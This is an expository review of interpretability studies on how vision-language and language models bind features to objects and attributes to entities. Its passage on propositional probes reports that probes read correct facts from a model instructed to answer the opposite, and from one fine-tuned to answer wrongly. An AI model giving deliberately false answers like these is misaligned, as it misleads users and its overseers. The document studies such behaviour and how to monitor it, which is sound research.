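Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B combines features when it completes captions such as "This is an image with a red square and a". At the last word, the model's vectors first grouped by the position of the missing object, most clearly in layers 19 and 20, and then by its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. Assouel and colleagues call the position vectors position IDs. These IDs are comparable to the binding IDs found in language models, but they use places in the image as tags.

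To find out which attention heads produce them, the experimenters ran the model on a second picture with the two objects swapped. They then copied the output of individual heads at the last word into the original run. If a head's output encodes the missing object's location, this should make the model retrieve the features of the object already named, since that object is at the copied location in the original picture. Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21. A separate group, mostly in layers 21 to 27, then retrieved the features from the image patches at the chosen location.

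In a further experiment, Assouel and colleagues changed the model's position information directly. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images, then used this average to swap the position information of two objects while leaving the rest of their keys unchanged. When asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of positions. The same change works whatever the objects are, so the position code does not depend on their features.

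This mechanism becomes less reliable when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues found weaker position IDs for grids of objects with repeated colours and shapes than for grids of more distinct objects. They then replaced the vector at the last word with an average from the more distinct grids where the target was in the same position.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
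|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement supplied the correct location and recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor location information must have caused some of the errors. The other half was not recovered, and large grids were difficult even when objects had distinct features.

Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the position IDs. The problem may start earlier, when the model matches the objects already named in the caption to places in the image. A description such as "red square" partly matches every red object and every square, so the resulting position may be less precise.

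Similar mechanisms appear in other models. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside the star. Sixteen attention heads located the panel while the model processed the word "star". Copying their outputs from a run where the answer was in another panel made the model name the letter in the corresponding panel 86 per cent of the time. Copying the outputs of random heads almost never had this effect. Other heads retrieved the letter later. The model can therefore link a shape to a letter without first combining them into a single code.

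Much of the position information seems to come from the image encoder. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, examined five models and found this information even in background tokens. Strengthening it across the whole image corrected up to 55 per cent of wrong answers about photographs. The questions were about spatial relations between objects, so the result may not apply to mispaired colours and shapes.

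### Pointing to one object at a time

People can avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether a model can do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates. They began with Molmo-7B, an open model already trained to point to objects this way. As it wrote each object's coordinates, its attention concentrated on that object, although the training had not directly rewarded this. Attention matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19.

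Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether attention affected the coordinates by replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. This had the greatest effect in layer 19, where a small set of heads, which they call search heads, accounted for the effect. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Blocking even a few of these from attending to the image substantially reduced accuracy, while blocking random heads did not.

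Objects here are numbered in the order Molmo normally points to them. When experimenters replaced the attention pattern for object 2 with the one for object 5, the model continued with object 6 and skipped the objects in between. When they replaced the pattern for object 5 with the one for object 2, the model went on to object 5 rather than starting again from object 3. When they swapped the two patterns, it continued from the farthest object it had reached. Molmo therefore seems to keep a record of its progress that returning to an earlier object doesn't erase. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar record in Qwen3-VL when it listed letters without writing coordinates.

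Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. For visual search, both versions trained on scenes with at most one target. Both were nearly perfect on new scenes with one target, even though the target's combination of colour and shape had not been a target in training. Only the version that wrote out the objects first remained accurate when there were more targets.

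For counting, the training scenes had up to 10 objects and the test scenes had 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well to the larger counts, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero. Pointing also generalised better on photographs, although both versions had difficulty there even with counts in the training range.

The direct version may have failed for reasons other than binding. If a scene with 50 objects contains 50 targets, there are no distractors and nothing to mispair. Such a scene also looks very different from the training scenes, which may have caused the failures. In the counting task, the direct version had never trained on an answer above 10. The pointing version numbered the objects as it listed them, so it could continue the sequence and use the last number.

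But numbering can't explain the whole advantage. Performance fell when dots replaced the coordinates, even though the descriptions were still numbered. It also fell when the model wrote each description before its coordinates, or produced a string of dots with no descriptions. The model did best when it gave each object's location first and then described the object, which suggests that the coordinates help it read features from one place at a time.

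### Does pointing bind the features?

Haputhanthri and colleagues describe pointing both as a solution to the binding problem and as a way to "evade" it, and the second description fits the mechanism better. If the model reads a colour and a shape from the same place, it doesn't need a vector that records the feature pairings of several objects at once. The spatial tokens already keep the features of different objects apart, and the written list preserves each pairing for later steps, so feature codes can remain fully reusable.

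This is still binding in the sense that the system as a whole records which features belong together. But the pointing version's success doesn't show that fine-tuning changed how the model represents an image before it starts to write. One test would be to make the fine-tuned model answer immediately, without pointing, on pairs of scenes with the same features in different combinations. If it did better than the original model, fine-tuning would have improved more than the procedure for reading the image.

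Pointing also depends on locating objects precisely. Jia and colleagues let nine models place numbered tags on images without extra training. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, tagging clearly improved only one model's accuracy. GPT-5 mini placed its tags imprecisely, and its accuracy on dot arrays fell from 48 to 18 per cent. In crowded scenes, models often left objects untagged, so handling objects one at a time didn't ensure that every object was included.

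## How language models link entities to their attributes

Language models face the binding problem whenever a text describes two things of the same kind. In the sentence "The CEO lives in Thailand and the nurse lives in France", the CEO and the nurse are entities, and the countries are their attributes. Swapping the countries produces a sentence with the same entities and attributes. Probes that detect "CEO" and "France" somewhere in the activations would give the same results for both sentences, so they can't be used to determine who lives where.

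### What separate token vectors change

A language model keeps a separate vector for each token, and attention can compare these vectors later. The pairing can therefore be a relation between two vectors, for example if "nurse" and "France" have matching tags, and doesn't have to be inside any single vector. Summing the word vectors would lose the pairing, as it does with coloured shapes.

Most language models process text from left to right, so a token's vector can include information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. If "nurse" comes before "France", the "France" vector can include information about the nurse, but the "nurse" vector can't include information about France. A probe that looked for the nurse's country only in the "nurse" vector would therefore fail, even if the model answered every question correctly.

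### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model adds matching tags to an entity and its attribute. They call these tags binding IDs. A tag doesn't describe the entity or the attribute, and only marks them as belonging together. In the example, the four vectors would be

z(CEO) = f(CEO) + b₁

z(Thailand) = g(Thailand) + c₁

z(nurse) = f(nurse) + b₂

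z(France) = g(France) + c₂

Here f and g give the content of each word, b₁ and c₁ are the entity and attribute versions of the first tag, and b₂ and c₂ are those of the second. To answer a question about the nurse, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches the nurse's.

These vectors are plain sums. If the countries in the sentence swap places, France gets c₁ and Thailand gets c₂, but the total of the four vectors stays the same. The tags therefore preserve the pairing only while the tokens remain separate. Binding in a single vector would need multiplication, but here the multiplication can happen later, when attention compares tokens. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that some attention heads compare tags this way.

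They tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-30B, with sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France". The model had to name the person's city, which also required recalling the country's capital. The example of the CEO and the nurse makes their tests easier to follow.

One prediction, called factorizability, is that the only information in a token's vectors that affects the answer is the token's content and its tag. Suppose another text begins "The pilot lives in Peru". The experimenters copy the activations for "Peru", at every layer, over those for "Thailand", and leave the other tokens' activations unchanged. If the copied activations contain only "Peru" and the first tag, the model should now answer as if the CEO lived in Peru, and its answers matched this prediction. Activations recording that Peru belongs to the pilot would have been of little use for a question about the CEO.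 When the experimenters replaced both the first person and the first country, the model linked the new person to the new country, and when asked about the old person, it gave nearly equal probabilities to all the candidates.

The other prediction is position independence. The models in these experiments use position information only when attention compares tokens, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its stored content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two entities past each other until they had traded positions, and the answers barely changed. Moving the attributes slightly favoured whichever attribute came later, regardless of which person the question was about. This looks like a general bias toward recent words, and Feng and Steinhardt corrected for it when they calculated accuracy.

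### Swapping the tags

The most direct test changes the tags without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first entity's vectors from the second entity's in each of 500 samples and averaged the differences. The content varies between samples and largely cancels out, so the average approximates b₂ − b₁. Adding it to the CEO's vectors and subtracting it from the nurse's should swap their tags. The same method estimates c₂ − c₁ for the countries.

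| Intervention | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the entities' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size instead | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original text. If the intervention had merely destroyed the pairing, the model would have answered at random and been right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means that it consistently gave the other person's attribute. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, so the content must have survived, and the answers depend on whether the tags match.

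Probes could not have established this, because they don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. The random vectors show that the effect depends on the change's direction, not just its size. The new pairing also affected further reasoning. In a task where LLaMA-65B had to work out a person's favourite colour from their city, swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy from 0.73–0.79 to 0.28 or less, and swapping both sets restored it to within two points of its original level.

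The tags apply to more than one kind of sentence. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts about three people with tags estimated from other tasks. Guessing on these texts would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Sentences like "The CEO and the nurse live in Thailand and France respectively" | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
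| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

The tags also vary continuously. Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by adding and subtracting multiples of existing ones, and many of these worked as long as the tags for different people were far enough apart. When two tags were close together, the model's accuracy was about chance.

Language models can also link entities to attributes by mechanisms other than binding IDs. In one multiple-choice task, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model was given a list of options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for the end of the word "Negative" with those from a list where its label was A. The tokens had the same text and place in both lists, so under the binding ID account nothing should have changed, but the model switched labels almost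 every time. The vectors for the option must therefore have contained its label, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

### Turning tags into statements

If tags link entities to attributes, a probe can use them too. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) combines ordinary feature probes with a measure of whether two tokens have matching tags, and uses the combination to read statements such as "lives in (nurse, France)" from a model's activations.

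The feature probes are linear. For each token, they return a name, a country, an occupation, a food or nothing. To decide which attribute belongs to whom, the tool needs a matrix H for which bᵢᵀHcⱼ is large when the tags match and small when they don't. Feng and colleagues estimate it from the model's behaviour:

1. They take a text about two people and move both people's tags to their midpoint, then do the same for the two countries' tags. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the correct country a probability of about 0.5.
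2. They add a small vector x to the first person and subtract it from the second. They also add a small vector y to the first country and subtract it from the second.
3. They measure F(x, y), the average probability of the correct country when they ask about each person.

Changing only the people's tags can't help, because the countries remain indistinguishable, and changing only the countries' tags can't help either. For small changes, F is therefore roughly ½ + xᵀHy, where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to x and y. The term xᵀHy is an interaction term like the ones that bind features within a single vector, but it connects two tokens. For each attribute that the feature probes find, the tool picks the person most similar to it under a measure based on H.

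Feng and colleagues built the tool on simple template sentences and Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each test passage described two people, with a country, an occupation and a food for each. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the templates as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They scored the tool with the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements in both the tool's list and the correct list divided by the number in either. The score was within 10 per cent of what they got by asking the model about each fact.

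The tool could not score highly by finding the features alone. If it found every feature but assigned each attribute to one of the two people at random, its average Jaccard index would be 0.36, and it would get all six statements right in only one passage out of 64. On the Spanish stories, the tool returned the complete correct list significantly less often than direct questioning did. Pairing errors may not be the main reason, because a failed feature probe also makes the list wrong, and the food probe worked less well in Spanish.

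The tool was also more accurate than the model's answers in three situations where something distorted those answers:

- When the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers got worse, but the probes remained accurate. The instruction came first, so it could have changed the vectors for the rest of the text.
- Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The probes still mostly recovered the correct statements from its activations.
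- In texts that paired people's genders with stereotypically male or female occupations, both the answers and the probes were less accurate when the pairing went against the stereotype. The probes were much less affected.

In the first two cases, the model seems to answer wrongly because of how it uses the pairing. The gender result suggests that bias can also affect the pairing itself, so a probe that reads the pairing can be wrong too. Feng and colleagues warn against using their probes to certify that a model is faithful to its input, since good results in three cases do not guarantee good results in others.

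### Order, words and direct pointers

Linking attributes to the right person is easy when there are only two people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups of linked items and found that models combine three signals. The positional signal encodes which group contains the answer, such as the second. The lexical signal encodes the word in the question, such as "nurse", and retrieves whatever is linked to it. The reflexive signal points directly to the answer.

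A pointer to the answer is useful because the model processes text from left to right. For the question "Who lives in France?", the answer "nurse" comes before "France" in the text, so the vector for "nurse" can't contain the word "France". Searching for "France" among the people's vectors would therefore fail. The model first has to get a pointer to the nurse from a later token.

To separate the three signals, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts and copied the vector of the last token from one run into the other. Their design works like this with more people added to the example:

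| | Pairs in the text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | CEO–Thailand, nurse–France, pilot–Peru, baker–Laos | Where does the baker live? | Laos |
| Second text | nurse–Thailand, CEO–Peru, pilot–France, baker–Laos | Where does the CEO live? | Peru |

If the vector copied from the second text encodes "the second pair", the model should answer "France", because France is in the second pair of the original text. The answer should be "Thailand" if the vector encodes "CEO", "Peru" if it points to "Peru", and still "Laos" if it has no effect.

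In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper and mattered most in the middle. A formula combining all three signals matched the model's next-word probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tested only the positional account in Gemma-2-2B, and also found it accurate at the ends of a list and much less accurate in the middle.

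A positional signal is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the pairing is independent of position. They changed where tokens appeared to be after the model had processed them, and a tag that means "second pair" would stay attached to its token during such a move. The tags can therefore encode order without depending on the token's current location. Feng and Steinhardt also found that nearby tags are easily confused, which fits the errors in the middle of long lists.

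A more serious disagreement concerns what else the vectors contain. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that only the content and the tag affect the answer. A lexical signal requires the vector for "France" to also contain a trace of "nurse". The results may differ because the lists differed in length, since order alone works well with two or three groups. Feng and Steinhardt's factorizability test would have detected a strong lexical signal in short texts, but it could not reveal one that matters mainly in long lists. An intervention can only separate explanations that predict different answers, and a text with two countries allows few different answers.

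Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for binding signals in the queries (q) and keys (k) of attention heads. To isolate one signal, such as order, the researchers compare keys that match the query in that respect with keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same:

ΔC = (average of qkᵀ for matching keys) − (average of qkᵀ for non-matching keys)

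The main directions of this matrix show which parts of the queries and keys produce the match. Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small attention heads they had trained on two known signals. Swapping the parts of two keys that encode both signals moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had a much smaller effect. They then used the method to find separate subspaces for order and lexical identity in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

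This method connects the binding signals to a specific computation, but it depends on researchers choosing the right signals to compare. In the small heads, it also failed to recover the correct number of dimensions when the two signals needed more dimensions than the head had.

### Several facts about each person

A single tag per person isn't enough if the text gives several facts of the same kind about one person. Suppose the CEO was born in Peru and lives in Thailand. If Peru and Thailand both have the CEO's tag, the tag doesn't distinguish the country of birth from the country of residence.

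Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, criticise earlier accounts for treating binding as one-dimensional. They propose that models arrange attributes in a grid, with one index for the entity and one for the relation:

| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: CEO | Peru | Thailand |
| Entity 2: nurse | Laos | France |

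Dai and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts both indices from the vectors of the attribute tokens. In Llama-3-8B, two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the vectors along the two most predictive directions, the points formed a grid. The grid is weak evidence by itself, because a regression that accurately predicts two indices will tend to arrange the points by those indices.

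The interventions are more convincing. Dai and colleagues moved attribute vectors towards 10,000 points across the plane and recorded how strongly the model favoured each attribute as the answer. Each attribute scored highest inside its own cell, and its score declined smoothly away from the centre. Increasingly strong disturbances along the plane's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbances along random directions had little or no effect. Shifting the relation index by one step also made the model favour the answer from the neighbouring cell.

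The grid extends the idea of binding IDs more than it contradicts it. If the entity and relation indices have their own directions, each attribute's vector can be the sum of its content, an entity tag and a relation tag. A plain sum is enough because each token has only one attribute to label. But Dai and colleagues used indirect questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", because a direct question would let the model match words in the text. Their results show that the grid can control the answer when word matching is less useful, but not how much the model relies on the grid for an ordinary question such as "Where does the nurse live?"

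### When the CEO and the nurse swap homes

So far, the facts have stayed the same throughout each text. Suppose the text continues, "Then the CEO and the nurse swap homes." A model could immediately update its record of who lives where, or it could keep the original tags and apply the swap only when someone asks a question.

Two studies support the second possibility, using texts about objects in boxes instead of people in countries. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote texts that listed the contents of seven boxes and then described objects being added, removed or moved. They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token of a question about one box. Probes for whether an object was in that box reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy on the objects in the text, where chance was about 50 per cent. Probes for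 where each object was, across all the boxes, stayed below 30 per cent, where chance was about 12 per cent.

The last token therefore seems to collect the contents of only one box. But a low score at one token doesn't rule out a full record spread over many tokens, which is how binding IDs work. Tang and colleagues also couldn't decode the updated contents from the sentences that described the changes, although a linear probe could miss information encoded nonlinearly.

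Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used interventions to trace how a model answers after a swap. In the example, the original text links the CEO to the first tag and the nurse to the second. Asked where the CEO lives after the swap, the model would change the CEO's tag to the second and then retrieve France from its original place in the text.

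Their results fit this sequence. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly through the swap sentence and the tokens after it, while information about the object came directly from where the text first mentioned it. If the model had rebuilt the whole record after the swap, information about the object should have reached the answer through the updated box. The pattern held when Oh and Demberg added more boxes and an irrelevant swap.

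They then searched Gemma-2-9B for the attention heads responsible and found that 38 of the 672 were enough for 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of the same size. One group of heads appears to pass on the place from which the model retrieves the object, rather than the object itself. Copying this group's attention pattern from a text that required a different place raised the score of the object at that place by 6.79. Copying it from a text that had different objects but required the same place raised the score of the new object by only 0.26.

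In the Gemma models, the tags appeared in both the queries and the keys of the relevant heads, while in the Llama models they appeared mainly in the keys. Different models can therefore produce the same answers through somewhat different mechanisms.

These findings complicate Feng and colleagues' claim that models form an internal "world state" that probes can read. Their tool finds features at separate tokens, compares the tags and assembles the statements itself, so its success doesn't show that any part of the model contains the assembled statements. They also tested it on texts in which nothing changes. After a swap, a tool that matched the original tags would probably report that the CEO still lives in Thailand, even if the model correctly answered "France".

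Removal seems to work differently from a swap. Tang and colleagues found that when a text removes an object from a box, the model marks the object with a tag that suppresses it as an answer, whichever box the question is about. If the same mechanism handled people and countries, a sentence saying that the nurse no longer lives in France could make the model less likely to answer "France" for someone else who still lives there. This would be a binding error, because the model would have represented the removal but not whom it concerned. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict errors that existing tests had missed, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

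### What makes the tags emerge

All these mechanisms arise in training, without being designed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when they arise. In their binding task, the input lists two entity-attribute pairs and then repeats one of the entities. For example, the correct output for "CEO Thailand nurse France nurse" is "France". The experiments used arbitrary tokens with new pairings each time, so the network couldn't memorise the answers.

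To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb separately averaged the network's vectors for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. They then replaced one average with the other at the last token and measured how often the network gave the other entity's attribute, which they call the flip rate. They did this with entities they had not used to calculate the averages.

The flip rate depended strongly on the variety of the training data. It was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens, but at or near 100 per cent with all the larger vocabularies. It was also 100 per cent when any token could be an entity or an attribute, and fell to 44 per cent when each token had only one of these roles in training. Li and Webb tested the networks trained with fixed roles by reversing those roles, so the lower flip rate in these networks may partly reflect a general difficulty with tokens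 in unfamiliar roles.

In a related task, the networks had to continue a pattern such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. Some networks trained on a small vocabulary solved new examples almost perfectly even though their flip rate was close to zero. The flip rate rose sharply with much more training. Correct answers to new examples are therefore not enough to show that a network uses abstract tags.

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity matters and that architecture is not decisive. Their strongest evidence is that a network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent on the binding task. However, this network received each token in its own section of the input, so it never had to recover the pairing from a mixture.

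The intervention was also narrower than Feng and Steinhardt's. It changed whether the question was about the first or second pair, but not the tags on the entities and attributes in the list. A network could pass this test by finding which pair matches the question and copying the attribute from that place, without tagging the attribute. Li and Webb acknowledge they don't know how the network without attention implements its solution.

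## What probes, sparse autoencoders and steering miss about binding

Most of the experiments in the last three sections were designed to test which features go together. In their 2025 workshop paper, Huang and colleagues complain that such work is unusual because research on neural networks has concentrated on decoding and reusing individual features and has overlooked how features are linked into objects. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call the success of algorithms that search for feature vectors impressive, but incomplete without an account of how networks combine features into relations. They also worry that if a network does bind features, these algorithms may give a distorted picture of the features themselves.

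### Three studies and what their inputs could show

The complaint fits some well-known studies better than others. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to predict geographical and temporal information from a language model's activations, one of two prominent probing results that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions. Each input named a single place, person or work, so the model had no second entity whose location or date it could confuse with the first's. The probes could show that the vector for a city contains its coordinates, but not whether the model would keep track of which of two events happened in which city.

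Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) found that a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board, including whether each of the 64 squares is empty or holds a black or white disc. Decoding the board state therefore shows which colour is on which square, so the objection that probes recover only separate features doesn't apply here. But there are only 128 combinations of disc colour and square, and the network could have a separate direction for each.

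In the third study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a language model. They found no pure feature for English prepositions, as Wattenberg and Viégas note, but did find one for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Ordinary text is full of entities and relations, so binding could have mattered here. However, the passages that activate a feature most strongly only show what content tends to be present. Testing whether the feature also depends on how that content is related would require pairs of passages with the same content in different relations.

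Other researchers studied relations well before 2024. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a 2019 result about BERT, in which a fixed matrix M makes the squared distance ‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² between two token vectors roughly equal to the number of steps between the two words in the sentence's parse tree. This probe measures a relation because it compares tokens. Feng and Steinhardt's work on entities and attributes dates from 2023. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that vision transformers can identify which patches belong together, and they limit the gap to features. Their original complaint is a fair criticism of a common way of using probes and sparse autoencoders, but it is too broad as a description of the field.

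### Why a "red triangle" latent may come from the training objective

Researchers call the hidden units of a sparse autoencoder latents, partly to avoid assuming that each one is a feature of the network. If every latent does stand for one feature, the list of active latents is a bag of features, which doesn't show which features belong to the same object. The sparsity penalty can produce a latent that is active only for red triangles even if the network has no code for that conjunction, so finding such a latent doesn't show that the network represents the conjunction.

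Suppose the network represents a red triangle as v(red) + v(triangle), where the two vectors are perpendicular and have length one. An autoencoder whose dictionary directions also have length one can reconstruct this sum exactly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for "red" and "triangle" | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One latent for "red triangle" | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

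The reconstruction error is zero in both rows, so the single latent has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller. But giving each combination its own latent can require a larger dictionary. In an example from Leask and colleagues, three colours and three shapes need six latents if each feature has its own, or nine if each combination does. A small autoencoder may therefore learn the features and a large one their combinations, even when both are trained on the same network.

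The combined latents can then misrepresent scenes with two objects. In this network, a scene with a red triangle and a blue circle has the same vector as a scene with a red circle and a blue triangle. The latents for "red triangle" and "blue circle" reconstruct that vector exactly, and so do those for "red circle" and "blue triangle". Because the autoencoder receives the same input for both scenes, it must activate the same latents. If "red triangle" is one of them, it will also be active for the second scene, which contains no red triangle.

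A tensor product code could produce a latent with the same name, and the name would be accurate because the conjunction has its own direction in that code. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether the latent responds differently to scenes with the same features in different pairings.

A sparse autoencoder can also fail to show a binding that is represented. In the standard design, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. In the two-slot matrix code described earlier, no weighted sum exceeds a threshold exactly when one of the slots holds a red square, so no single latent can stand for "red square", even though the vector records the pairing.

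### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for composite latents in autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They first moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they must have contained information the smaller autoencoder lacked. Others duplicated information it already had, and some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

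They then trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's dictionary, which contained the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2. The meta-SAE learned to write each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, along with less obvious ones such as words starting with a capital E. To test whether the breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

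This is good evidence that many latents are not basic units, but weaker evidence of where the composites come from. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance of the dictionary directions. If a latent's direction were a sum of feature vectors plus an interaction term, the meta-SAE would recover the sum and leave the interaction in the remaining 45 per cent. But a small dictionary of meta-latents could leave as much variance unexplained even if there were no interactions. The results are compatible both with composites created by the sparsity penalty and with conjunctions that the network encodes. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

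### Attempts at repair

Several newer designs try to prevent composite latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains two autoencoders together and penalises latents in the first whose directions the second can rebuild from a few parts. OrtSAE penalises pairs of latents with similar directions. Either method could improve the dictionary for a network that only adds features. But if the network represents both features and their products, the direction for a red square overlaps with those for other red things and other squares. Either penalty would then also discourage a latent that correctly represents the conjunction, which could make the output more like a list of separate features.

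Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. The early latents therefore have to cover broad features and can't leave gaps for specialised latents to fill. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026), this substantially reduces composite latents on a standard benchmark but doesn't eliminate them. The paper's variant repeatedly retrains the autoencoder and keeps the latents that matter most for the language model's predictions, ending with a core of 197. This makes the latents more consistent between training runs but doesn't address how features are paired.

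In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange latents in a hierarchy where a child can be active only if its parent is. They show that overlap in activity is a poor guide to which latents are related. In one of their autoencoders, a latent for time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning" was weakly active whenever another latent responded to words like "Republican" and "Democrat". By the usual criterion of overlap, the political latent would count as a special case of the time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. A tree suits conjunctions less well than it suits narrower versions of a single feature, because "red square" is a special case of both "red" and "square", and each latent in the tree has only one parent.

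*PolySAE* (2026) comes closest to the mathematics of binding because it adds terms for products of two or three latents to the autoencoder's reconstruction. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations only by adding up directions, so it can't distinguish a concept composed of "star" and "coffee", such as Starbucks, from a text where the two merely occur together. Across four language models, PolySAE raised the F1 score of probes on the latents by about 8 per cent on average, with a similar reconstruction error.

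Products of latents can represent the interaction within one object, but they can't recover a pairing that the latents have lost. Suppose the latents for red, blue, square and circle all equal 1 in two scenes, one with a red square and a blue circle, the other with a blue square and a red circle. Their products also equal 1 in both scenes, so both get the same reconstruction. The best shared reconstruction is the midpoint between the true vectors x₁ and x₂, which leaves an average squared error of ‖x₁ − x₂‖²/4. For the tensor product code with perpendicular vectors of length one, that is half the squared length of either scene's vector. The encoder could avoid this error by giving the latents different strengths in the two scenes or by learning conjunction latents. The limitation also matters less where a token describes a single object, which may be common in text.

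### When an adjective removes a noun's latents

If a sparse autoencoder's active latents formed a simple bag of features, adding a compatible property should add latents and leave the old ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by putting up to five adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and comparing the latents active at the noun with and without them. Across 200 sequences, the adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents active for the noun alone, and more adjectives switched off more latents. By contrast, in an artificial model with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders behaved almost exactly like a bag of features.

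Autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active latents could never pass this test, because they have to switch one off for each one they switch on. But the loss was similar in other designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, so a fixed limit alone can't explain it.

Bolik and colleagues conclude that outside idealised settings, latents don't combine as a simple bag of features. Their result does not establish that the language models contain interactions. Suppose "yellow" always adds the same vector u to the noun's token. The weighted sum for a latent with weights w then changes by w·u, whatever the noun is. If w·u is negative, a weakly active latent can fall below its threshold even though the network only added two vectors. In Gemma 3 270M, most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had values near zero at the noun, which fits this kind of small shift. Bolik and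 colleagues argue, though, that interference between directions is unlikely to explain the whole loss. A more direct test for interactions would measure whether "yellow" shifts a latent's weighted sum by different amounts for shovels and buckets. Because each phrase describes a single object, that experiment would still not test whether the model keeps two objects' properties apart.

### Echo features

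If a network binds features with matrices, a dictionary may contain several directions for the same feature. Wattenberg and Viégas derive this for a vector z = x + Ay, where x and y are two items, each containing some of the same m possible features, and A is a fixed matrix. Writing aᵢ and bᵢ for the weights of feature i in x and y, we get

z = (a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ) + (b₁Av₁ + … + bₘAvₘ)

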